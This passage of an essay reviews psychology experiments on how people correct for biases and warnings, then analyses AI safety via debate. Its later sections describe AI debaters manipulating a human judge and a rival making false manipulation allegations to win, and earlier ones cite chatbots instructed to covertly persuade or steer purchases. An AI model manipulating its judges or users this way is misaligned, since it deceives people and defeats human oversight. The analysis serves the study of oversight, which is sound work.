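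Decoster and Claypool's favourable averages don't outweigh these results. A meta-analysis has the faults of the studies it combines, and if researchers tended to publish the experiments that worked, its averages are too high. Some experiments did fail. *Priming, Contrast, and Category Accessibility in Impression Formation*, for example, reports a study that found neither priming nor contrast, although participants remembered the relevant words better than the irrelevant ones.

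Neither multi-laboratory project reminded people of the sentences, so neither tested the reversal. But if the bias B is only 0.08 points, a correction helps only if it is smaller than 0.16 points, and nobody can make an adjustment that small on a scale of whole numbers. A person who noticed the sentences and took off a single point would be far less accurate than one who noticed nothing. The flexible correction model can accommodate this, since under it people can correct for a bias that isn't there. The priming reversals are still weak evidence about how well people judge the size of an influence, because the influence may have been close to zero and the groups were small.

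### A disliked speaker gains from correction

Persuasion is a better case to study because people can easily suspect that their feelings about a speaker affect what they think of a proposal. In both of the 1998 experiments by Petty and colleagues, Ohio State students read a speech in favour of making final-year students pass comprehensive exams. They first read an interview in which the speaker, who used to work at the rival University of Michigan, either praised Ohio State students or called them less mature than Michigan students. Just before the students rated the proposal, the experimenters asked half of them to keep their feelings about the speaker from influencing their ratings, without mentioning the direction or size of that influence.

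The first experiment had 120 students and also varied whether the arguments were strong (graduates of universities with such exams had starting salaries more than $4,000 higher) or weak (the exams motivated students by making them anxious). Attitudes are in standardised units, where zero is about average.

| Group | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Advantage of the likable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
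| No request | 0.18 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| Request to avoid bias | −0.07 | 0.23 | −0.30 |

The likable speaker's advantage became a slight disadvantage. The change between the two rows was reliable (p < 0.01), but the original advantage was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Petty and colleagues interpret the second row as showing no effect. Strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.58 on average, and the request did not reliably change that gap.

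Most of the correction came from students who had read the insulting interview. They became 0.58 more favourable, while those with the likable speaker became 0.25 less favourable, a change that was not significant. Petty and colleagues suggest that students who disliked the proposal may have doubted that a pleasant speaker had swayed them, or may have been keener to be fair to someone they disliked. The study had no group that read a neutral interview, so it can't show how much of the original bias came from each speaker.

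The second experiment used only the strong arguments and varied how carefully students were likely to read. Some learned that the exams might begin the following year and had to remember a single digit. Others learned that the exams were ten years away and had to remember seven digits. Without a request to correct, the likable speaker's advantage on a scale from −16 to +16 was 6.14 points among the distracted students (12.14 against 6.00) and 0.57 among the attentive ones (9.00 against 8.43), so the attentive students had almost nothing to correct.

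They corrected anyway. Across both groups together, the request turned an average advantage of 3.36 points for the likable speaker into one of 2.35 for the dislikable speaker, a correction of 5.71. If the distracted and attentive students corrected by that same amount, the likable speaker's remaining advantage was

6.14 − 5.71 = 0.43 among the distracted students,

0.57 − 5.71 = −5.14 among the attentive students.

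This matches the pattern that Petty and colleagues report. The request eliminated the speaker's influence among distracted students and reversed it among attentive ones, so that they found the speaker who had insulted them more persuasive. The attentive students made an unneeded correction. They seem to have corrected for the influence such a speaker usually has, and apparently couldn't tell that he hadn't influenced them.

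The experiment had only 56 students in eight groups, about seven in each. Petty and colleagues found no sign that the two kinds of reader corrected differently (p > 0.6), but with so few people they could have missed a considerable difference. They also don't report a separate test of the reversal among attentive students.

A football match also complicates the result. About halfway through the planned experiment, Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team, and the students who took part afterwards were analysed separately. The request had no effect on those students, who also reported trying less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker (4.9 on an 11-point scale, against 7.5 before the defeat). Excluding them was reasonable, given where the speaker had worked, but the overshoot therefore appeared only while dislike of him was mild. People who feel that their dislike is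 justified may not correct at all.

### Evidence that arrives and is then withdrawn

Someone who adds a piece of evidence to her judgment and later removes it should end up where she began. Experimenters can test this by comparing her with a person who never saw the evidence, whose judgment stands in for T. *Overcorrection (2004)*, a legal analysis of the problem, describes a study in which participants evaluated two job candidates. Both had two positive letters of recommendation, and the second also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. Participants rated the second candidate higher, although the valid evidence about both was the same. If the negative letter had taken 15 points off his rating, they must have added back more than 15 in correcting for it.

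Mock jurors have also overcorrected. In a 1980 experiment by Hatvany and Strack, which Strack and colleagues summarise, jurors learned that a piece of evidence they had already seen was invalid. When the evidence had pointed to the defendant's guilt, they judged her less guilty than did jurors who had never seen it. They corrected less when it had pointed to her innocence.

People seem to correct more for evidence that looks more powerful. *When strong evidence has less impact than weak evidence* (Schul and Goren, 1997) reports three experiments in which mock jurors received either strong or weak testimony against a defendant. Jurors allowed to use the testimony judged the defendant guiltier when it was strong, but jurors told to ignore it judged the defendant guiltier when it was weak. Each experiment varied the testimony's strength differently, using the witness's confidence, hints in the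 wording about the witness's age, or how abnormal the defendant's actions were.

Schul and Goren's jurors rated guilt lower when they corrected for strong testimony than when they corrected for weak testimony. If they had no idea of the influence's size and always subtracted some middling amount, they would have corrected too much for weak testimony and too little for strong, and the ratings would have differed in the other direction. Their corrections therefore grew faster than the influence did. Suppose that weak testimony adds 5 points to a rating of guilt and strong testimony adds 15. Jurors who subtract 6 and 22 would produce the observed pattern, with errors of −1 and −7, but so would jurors who subtract 2 and 15, with errors of +3 and 0. Only a comparison with a group that never read the testimony could show whether the jurors corrected too much.

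Some apparent overcorrections may be sensible inferences. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility (2007)* reports two experiments in which a mistake damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. If a witness is certain and wrong, his certainty means little, and a juror may reasonably doubt the rest of what he says. She would then think the defendant less guilty than if the witness had never testified, without having overcorrected. This could explain verdicts that follow a discredited witness, but it fits the experiment on abnormal actions less well, and it is hard to see why an irrelevant letter should count in a candidate's favour.

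Favourable information can produce the same overshoot. In experiments on false claims about politicians, people who learned that a flattering claim was untrue ended up with a worse opinion of the politician, while a damaging claim continued to do harm after it was corrected. People may have overestimated how much the flattery had swayed them, or blamed the politician for it. Either way, the rule that people correct more for negative information, which Strack and colleagues drew from priming and jury studies, doesn't always hold.

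Undercorrection is at least as well documented as overcorrection, for instance among the mock jurors who heard about an illegal wiretap and were told to ignore it. Strack and colleagues also describe work by Larry Jacoby and others in which reading a list of unknown names made those names seem famous later. When participants first had to say whether they recognised a name from the list, they made this mistake less often, but the effect did not reverse.

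These experiments suggest that people correct too little when they still believe the information or can't see how it affected them, and too much when its influence is conspicuous and they think the information is worthless. The jurors in Sommers and Kassin's study who overcorrected for an unreliable recording fit this pattern, and so do some jurors who worry about prejudice. Strack and colleagues cite a study in which a hint that the defendant was gay made less dogmatic jurors more lenient towards him. But no single experiment has compared these conditions, and one that did might not show the same pattern.

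### How much to correct when the size is uncertain

An unbiased guess about the size of a bias can still make a judgment worse. Suppose that someone judges many cases and that the bias B varies among them. Let m be the average of B². Her estimate of the bias in each case is B + e, where the error e averages zero, has variance v and is unrelated to B. If she subtracts a fraction k of her estimate, the error that remains is

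B − k(B + e) = (1 − k)B − ke.

Squaring this and averaging over many cases gives the mean squared error. The product of B and e averages zero, which leaves

(1 − k)²m + k²v.

The first term is the bias she failed to remove, and the second is the noise she added by correcting. To find the best fraction, set the derivative with respect to k to zero:

−2(1 − k)m + 2kv = 0,

k = m / (m + v).

Let m = 100 and v = 225, so a typical bias is about 10 points and a typical error in estimating it is about 15.

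| Fraction of the estimate subtracted | Error from remaining bias | Error from the estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.31 (the best fraction) | 48 | 21 | 69 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 56 | 81 |
| 0.62 | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 225 | 225 |

Subtracting the whole estimate more than doubles the mean squared error, even though her estimates are right on average. If she estimates the bias in a case at 13 points, she should subtract about 4. Subtracting any fraction of her estimate below 2m / (m + v), here 0.62, is better than making no correction. Full correction is better than none only when v is smaller than m, meaning that her estimates typically miss by less than the size of the bias.

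This makes some undercorrection look more reasonable. A rater who removes the best fraction leaves 69% of the average bias in place. An experimenter who compared group averages would conclude that the rater had corrected too little, although no other fraction would have worked better with the information the rater had. The people who added back too much for a withdrawn letter seem to have made the opposite mistake by treating their guesses as precise. If someone also exaggerates, doubling every estimate, the best fraction is halved.

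Better information about the size of the bias lets her correct it more accurately. If v falls from 225 to 25, the best fraction rises to 0.80 and the mean squared error drops to 20. Records of past judgments can help even when she can't tell how large the bias is in an individual case. Suppose they show that her bias averages 8 points with a standard deviation of 6. Then m is still 100, because 8² + 6² = 100, but she can ignore her own estimates and subtract 8 every time, which leaves a mean squared error of 36. That is about half the error that remains when she subtracts the best fraction of her estimates with v at 225.

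She can't learn m or v from introspection. She needs either cases where someone later established the right answer or a comparison with people who weren't exposed to the influence. The wine judge could get both figures by guessing how much the price had swayed her and then scoring the same wines blind.

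## What happens when people are warned about AI-made persuasion

Someone who has argued with a chatbot can't judge the issue again as if they hadn't, the way a wine judge can rescore a bottle blind. Lawmakers have mostly turned to labels and warnings instead. Experimenters test these by giving people the same message with or without a warning. If the message influences the warned group less, people have corrected for something, but their judgments may be no more accurate. To test accuracy, an experiment also needs a group that never saw the message, or an honest message that people might wrongly come to distrust.

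### Labels that name only the source

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure the week before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A second group saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both identifying the chatbot as an AI. Their support rose by 13.1 points, although 97.8% of them remembered the label.

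People probably learned nothing from the warning, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. That explanation doesn't fit an earlier experiment with written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by the AI model GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Only 31% of the people without a label thought an AI was the author, while 94.6% of those given the AI label believed it. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed this by an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence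 interval −1.73 to 1.96).

The flexible correction model is a better explanation. Someone who learns that an AI wrote a message still has no theory of which way the message is biased, because an AI can argue for any side.

Ignoring the label may also have been reasonable. Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o for evidence and expert endorsements, then corrected factual errors by hand. A reader who learns something true and relevant has a reason to change her mind whoever wrote it, so by her own standards she has nothing to correct. But every message was made this way, so the experiment can't distinguish readers who found the evidence sound from readers who would have accepted anything. Adding messages with weak arguments would have helped to tell these readers apart.

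The researchers also asked participants how accurate the message was, which is a partial test for overcorrection. The AI label did not significantly lower these ratings, so people did not come to distrust honest text because an AI had written it. Older participants may be an exception, since the message persuaded them about 3 points less when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human expert. The text was identical, so they were either too wary of the AI or too trusting of the expert.

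### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

A third group in the British experiment saw a more detailed card. Besides the AI label, it had the notice "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, and its actual instructions, which included an order to keep its aim secret. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. Their support then rose by only 6.3 points.

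These participants knew about the influence and its direction, but had to guess its size. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and reported looking more for flaws in the arguments. Unlike the students in Petty and colleagues' experiment, they may have not only discounted the arguments but also weighed them more carefully. However, they described their thinking only after giving their final opinions.

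Was halving the influence the right amount? Let g be the shift in support that the chatbot's evidence justified. The average error is 12.6 − g without a label and 6.3 − g with the full disclosure. The disclosure therefore made the average opinion more accurate if

g < (12.6 + 6.3) / 2 = 9.45,

and less accurate if the evidence justified a larger shift. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, with no version restricted to sound arguments and none to misleading ones, so the results don't show which side of 9.45 is correct. The right answer presumably differs between policies. Yet the disclosure cut persuasion by similar amounts on the more persuadable half of the issues (7.6 points) and the less persuadable half (6.2), which hints that people applied a fairly standard discount.

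A warning that names the promoted items can have much less effect when people don't mind the promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report two experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote these books, 61.2% of participants chose one. Another group was told in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each, and 55.5% chose one.

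A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The chatbot raised that rate by about 41 percentage points without the warning and 35 with it. Overcorrection would have pushed the rate below 20%, but the warned group still picked sponsored books about 55% of the time. The 5.7-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the standard errors allow for anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the warning may have had a modest effect.

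Motivation probably explains much of this. Sponsorship doesn't make a novel less enjoyable, and a shopper who likes the sound of a book has little reason to give it up. Participants also may not have connected the labels with bias in the chatbot's advice. Even with the labels on screen, they scored only 35.1% on a measure of whether they noticed steering and could identify the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues later explained the experiment and again offered participants a dollar in place of their book. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from between 30% and 39%, and it fell just as much among people who had known about the sponsorship from the start.

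Personal tailoring is another influence that people may not object to. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants. They showed participants political advertisements from Facebook, some of which suited the participant's personality. A popup warning covered some of these tailored advertisements until the participant closed it. Its final version began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you." Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was on a five-point scale.

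| Study | Extra persuasiveness from tailoring | Reduction with the popup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the popup's effect was practically zero because it was within 0.126 points of zero, but that margin is wide compared with the advantage of tailoring. In the last study, the popup removed over a third of the advantage, and the 90% confidence interval extends to a reduction of 0.115 points, or about two thirds. The safer conclusion is that tailored advertisements kept some of their advantage. The ratings are also an awkward measure of correction, because someone who accepts that an advertisement suits her personality can truthfully call it persuasive while resolving to ignore it. Carrella and colleagues suggest that the popup may even have confirmed how well the advertisement suited her. They checked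 that participants in the later studies understood the instructions, but participants could understand them without believing each popup.

### Bias in a person's own writing

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied an influence that is harder to notice by having people write short essays while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The second of their two experiments had 1,097 participants, who had given their opinions weeks earlier and now wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation immediately afterwards reduced the shift.

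Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people "to be careful" because the AI was going to be biased, or had been. By that description, participants learned that the AI was biased but had to work out the direction themselves. That shouldn't have been hard with the suggestions in front of them, yet most found the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Even after a warning, they seem not to have met the first condition for correction.

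Source confusion could explain why. A writer who has just argued for fracking in an essay may not know which of her reasons she would have thought of alone. In the first experiment, with 1,485 participants, the AI's suggestions changed opinions more than a list of the same arguments did. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words, so writing the AI's words can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

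### Videos that people know to be fake

A faked video of a confession is not evidence of guilt, so viewers who know the video is fake should judge the person in it as if they had never seen it.

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake, a video that uses AI to show someone saying something they never said. In it, a fictional official called John Carter admits to taking a bribe. They also filmed a real version with an actor. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched one of the videos and rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Some first read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". To provide a baseline, a control group watched a version in which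 noise drowned out the confession. Their average rating was −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Fake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the fake confession raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. The specific warning reduced that difference by 1.52 points (63%), to 0.91.

The video still influenced people who believed the warning, so disbelief does not explain the remaining effect. In the first experiment, which had 175 participants, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, while the control group's was −0.40. More than half of the 52 relied on what Carter had said in the video when asked to explain their ratings. A third experiment, in which 223 people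 in Britain saw a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, produced a similar pattern but had no control group.

Carter is fictional, so some viewers may have treated the confession as a plot detail establishing that he took the bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in people's explanations but acknowledge that they can't rule it out. If it happened, part of the 0.91 points reflects confusion about the task, and people may be better at discounting deepfakes of real politicians.

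*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) replicated the basic result in two experiments with 1,250 Britons each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake of a witness accusing a fictional politician. The warning appeared for at least five seconds before the video and described the content as "likely to be false". It made people more inclined to think the video was fake and lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who never saw the video did. Since "likely" leaves some chance that the accusation was true, a little remaining suspicion was reasonable.

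In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The attack on her character lowered the guilt ratings but made the warning less effective, perhaps because there was less belief left to remove. Even together, the attack and the warning cut the video's influence by only about half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their account of an event. Participants who discarded the accusation would no longer know who was driving, since nobody offered another suspect.

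### Doubt about real content

The right-hand column of the table for John Carter shows how warnings affected people who watched the real confession and so had nothing to correct. The generic warning lowered their guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not significantly increase belief that the video was fake. These viewers discounted a real confession because fake ones exist. A little extra doubt may be fair when deepfakes are common, but warnings should add more doubt about the fake video than about the real one. The generic warning did lower the guilt rating more for the fake video (1.41 points against 0.69), but the experiment found no reliable difference in the warnings' effect between the two videos.

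Merely raising the possibility of bias can change a judgment. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gave the judges of AI debates no warning about possible bias and asked about it only after the verdict.

Some viewers of the real confession received the specific warning, which was false in their case. They rated Carter's guilt at 1.29 and, on average, leaned towards thinking the video was a deepfake. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, the same false warning barely changed how fake the real video seemed, and the drop in her guilt rating (from 2.00 to 1.56) was not significant. A false warning may do harm mainly when people find it plausible, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to establish this.

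Spearing and colleagues also found that warned participants trusted the voiceover less, which they present as a sign that distrust can spread. The finding is weak evidence of an unneeded correction, because the voiceover introduced a witness participants had just learned was probably fake. They had good reason to doubt the voiceover, especially when it praised her.

### Warnings after the fact

Researchers who show people false claims usually end with a debriefing, which explains what was false and why they showed it. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested whether debriefing reverses the effects of the false claims. They recruited 1,827 people for studies of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and elections. Before any debriefing, people who had seen the vaccine misinformation were 14.3 percentage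 points more hesitant about vaccines than people who had seen harmless content. In a group that answered after a standard debriefing, the gap was 8.4 points. The 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have removed two fifths of the effect or none of it. Debriefings worked more consistently on nonpolitical myths, such as that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

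Clayton and colleagues then designed a better debriefing. Immediately after answering the questions about their beliefs, participants read a detailed fact-check and had to tick a box confirming they knew they had seen false information. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. In the full sample of another study, early debriefing alone did not work, so the fact-check and the box probably mattered. A fact-check lets people form a new judgment instead of adjusting the old one.

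The box makes the improvement harder to interpret, because people who have just affirmed that a claim is false may repeat that in their next answer without believing it. Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the change is sincere and lasts. A correction can also go too far. One version had participants affirm that there was no evidence that COVID-19 "was created in a Chinese lab". Some may have taken this to rule out a laboratory accident as well, which several US intelligence agencies consider the more likely origin.

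Other studies suggest that the effects of a thorough debriefing can last at least a few days. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers debriefed 123 people after a study of false memories, and very few of the 101 who answered a survey three days later still had a false memory. Participants who resented the deception may have been less likely to reply. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. Belief in the fake stories had declined, and the debriefing also made people less likely to believe fake stories they had not seen before. They may have become better at spotting falsehoods or more suspicious of news in general, and only their reaction to new true stories could show which.

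## What an opponent's warning can give the judge of an AI debate

The experimenters who warned people about deepfakes and chatbots gained nothing if those people overreacted. In an AI debate, the system giving the warning can benefit from an overreaction, because it wins when the judge turns against its opponent. The original proposal for AI debate still relied on such warnings to keep the judge safe.

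### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. Two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge, who may be told to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing", then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Each system is trained to win, so the verdict both selects an answer and rewards the behaviour that won. After training, people can use a system's opening answer without running the debate.

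In one example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can assess the passport problem without having thought of it himself, because Alice raised it. Irving and colleagues expect strong debaters to find the line of argument that decides the question, much as an amateur can tell from one game of Go which of two professionals is probably better. The comparison is limited because few problems are two-player zero-sum games, as Kovařík and Carey (2019) acknowledge in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

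A problem about prime numbers shows how a weak judge could check a strong debater. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong if they add up to 170. Her opponent, Bob, points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and check whether that number is prime.

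Let H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has some statement that survives every possible reply. With more rounds, debate can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Irving and colleagues prove that for any such problem one can choose a fast judge with whom perfect play gives the right answer. The proof lets the designer choose the judge, whereas a human judge arrives with his own biases.

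They offer the theorem only as an analogy. The proposal rests on the empirical premise that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". To test this, they trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs, one honest and one dishonest, then argued for different digits by revealing three pixels each to the classifier, which acted as judge. The honest program won for 88.9% of the images. Neither program could falsify a pixel, so the dishonest one could mislead only by its choice of pixels, and the honest one could respond only by revealing more of the image. The experiment supports refuting a lie with evidence, but it has no bearing on warnings because the programs had no way to give one.

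### The argument that an opponent protects the judge

Irving and colleagues worried that an advanced AI might "mind hack" a judge, using text alone to make him do something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough. If Alice needed several, Bob could win by pointing out the attempt. They also suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater had revealed it. Applied to ordinary manipulation, such as a confident tone or a slanted comparison, the argument has four premises:

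1. When Alice manipulates the judge, Bob detects it.
2. Bob does better by reporting the manipulation than by keeping quiet.
3. The judge believes the report.
4. Once he believes it, he reaches a better verdict.

Bob is most likely to detect manipulation if the two systems are equally capable, which is easy to arrange by using two copies of one model. Irving and colleagues also propose letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, even if refuting them is still hard. However, training might teach Alice a style that judges happen to trust, with nothing in her activations that marks it as a trick. Bob would then see the style without seeing how it affects this judge.

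The zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to report what he finds, as long as an accusation helps him more than another argument of the same length would. But training may not preserve his ability to do so. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies, which lets one of them lie and win for a while. The judge would especially need a warning during that time, but Bob would be poorly prepared to give one.

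Whether the judge believes Bob depends partly on what Alice has already done. A judge who finds Alice convincing may well think that a losing debater would accuse her whatever she had said, and people tend to see less bias in themselves than in others. Participants in an online discussion of the proposal raised the harder case of a judge with a weakness like a software bug that lets an attacker take over a computer. If Alice exploited such a weakness, nothing Bob said afterwards could help.

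The premise that lies are harder to tell than to refute does little to support the last step. It concerns false claims about the question, such as a wrong count of primes, which Bob can break down until the judge can check them. An allegation of manipulation is a claim about the judge's own mind, and he can't settle it by introspection. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. He then has to correct for it, which requires every condition in Wilson and Brekke's chain.

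Even a perfect correction only returns the judge to the opinion he would have formed without the manipulation, and that opinion may be wrong. If Alice was manipulating him towards the right answer, removing her influence can lead him to a wrong one. Correction therefore improves the verdict only if the judge's uninfluenced opinion is more accurate than his influenced one. This is likely when debaters use manipulation mostly to support false answers, but the rules of the game don't guarantee it.

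### Which conditions Bob can meet

A specific allegation, such as "Alice repeated that figure four times to make it seem established", helps make the judge aware of a possible bias. It prompts him to examine his present opinion and gives him something to look for in the transcript. It also gives a direction for the bias, since Bob will nearly always allege that the judge has become too favourable to Alice. Bob may be wrong about this, because a judge who disliked Alice's repetition may already have marked her down for it. If that judge believes Bob, he will mark her down a second time.

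Motivation should be less of a problem for the judge of a debate than it was for jurors, because he is trying to find the right answer and has no reason to keep an influence he considers misleading. His existing beliefs are a greater obstacle. Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument from Bob would succeed if Alice opened with a falsehood the judge already believed. The judge might not regard her influence as unwanted, because he would think she had stated a fact.

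Bob can do little to improve the judge's control over his own response. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the emotionally convincing one. The judge may also have trouble separating a misleading claim from what he knew before, as readers of an essay on the Revolutionary War did.

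The greatest difficulty is knowing how large the bias is. Suppose the judge rates from 0 to 100 how likely Alice's answer is to be right, and picks Alice if the rating is above 50. Suppose also that Alice's manipulation has added 10 points to the rating.

| Rating without manipulation | Actual rating | Rating after the right discount of 10 | Discount that Bob needs in order to win |
|---|---|---|---|
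| 45 | 55 | 45 | More than 5 |
| 55 | 65 | 55 | More than 15 |

In the first case, the manipulation decided the debate, and Bob can win by stating its size truthfully. In the second case, Alice would have won anyway, and Bob can win only if the judge overcorrects. Claiming 20 points wins both debates for Bob if the judge believes it, so training that rewards winning will favour the larger claim. The judge can't check the claim, because he sees only his actual rating and not the one he would have given without the manipulation.

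Bob can also allege manipulation when there was none. The rating of 55 in the first row might be a judge's uncontaminated opinion, and lowering it by more than 5 would then make Bob win a debate that Alice should have won. People who received a false warning about the real video of John Carter's confession became less sure of his guilt, and the experimenters who warned them, unlike Bob, did not stand to win anything.

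### An allegation as evidence

An allegation tells the judge something only if Bob makes it more often when it is true. Suppose that Alice manipulates the judge in 30% of debates. Bob alleges manipulation in 90% of those debates and in 60% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an allegation is true is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 0.39.

Bob reports nearly all the manipulation that occurs, but he also often alleges it when there is none. His allegation raises the probability of manipulation from 30% to 39%, so most of his allegations are false.

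Suppose manipulation, when it occurs, adds exactly 10 points to the judge's rating of Alice. After an allegation, a judge who subtracts nothing is wrong by 10 points in 39% of cases, for a mean squared error of 0.39 × 100 = 39. If he subtracts the full 10 points, he is right in those cases but wrong by 10 in the other 61%, for an error of 61. The best discount is the probability multiplied by the bias, or 3.9 points, which leaves an error of about 24. The rest of the table comes from the same calculation for other habits Bob might have.

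| Bob alleges manipulation when it happened | Bob alleges it when it did not | Probability that an allegation is true | Error with no discount | Error with a discount of 10 | Best discount | Error with the best discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 79 | 21 | 7.9 | 16 |
| 90% | 60% | 39% | 39 | 61 | 3.9 | 24 |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 30 | 70 | 3.0 | 21 |

These errors apply only to debates in which Bob makes an allegation. Over all debates, if Bob's habits are those in the middle row, a judge who ignores every allegation has a mean squared error of 30, the same as if he had never heard them. A judge who believes every allegation and subtracts 10 has a mean squared error of 45, because he goes wrong in the 42% of debates where the allegation is false and the 3% where Bob misses real manipulation.

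A judge who knew all the percentages could do better still by subtracting 3.9 points from Alice after an allegation and about 1 point when Bob made none, for an overall error of 19. But if he ignored Bob's allegations and subtracted 3 points from Alice in every debate, his error would be 21. The allegations therefore add very little to what he could gain from knowing how often Alice manipulates him.

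Taking allegations at face value is better than ignoring them when more than half are true. With these numbers, that means Bob must make false allegations in fewer than 39% of the debates without manipulation. The percentages are invented, and real manipulation would not always add 10 points, but the judge would still need to know how often Bob makes false allegations.

### Answers, penalties and track records

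Defenders of debate can reply that Alice gets to answer Bob's allegations, though this works best when they are about the transcript and she has something to quote. If Bob claims that she quoted a study out of context, for example, she can supply the rest of the passage. But if he claims that her calm tone has lulled the judge, she can only deny it, and her denial is weak evidence because a manipulator would deny it too.

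*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post on the theory of debate, states the assumption behind this reply, which is that every bad "defeater" (an argument against a proposal) has a defeater of its own that explains why it is bad. The post makes this assumption because nobody has an independent source of truth for telling real defeaters from fake ones, so an AI trained to produce them could learn to talk people out of almost anything. Even if the assumption holds, Alice still has to find the explanation and get the judge to accept it. As a partial check, Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for his opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes his mind at the end, the debate isn't working.

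Penalties could make false allegations rarer. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and Bob expects to win only 20% of the time. His expected score is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

If a false allegation raises Bob's chance of winning to 40%, his expected score rises by 0.4 to −0.2. An auditor who exposes one false allegation in ten would have to fine him more than 4, over four times the penalty for losing, to make the allegation unprofitable. Irving and colleagues propose a gentler way to discourage a debater who is behind from gambling. The judge would give Alice a score anywhere between −1 and 1 and give Bob the opposite score, so Bob would risk a lower score if he made a desperate move that made a bad defeat more likely. This would not deter an allegation that improves Bob's average score.

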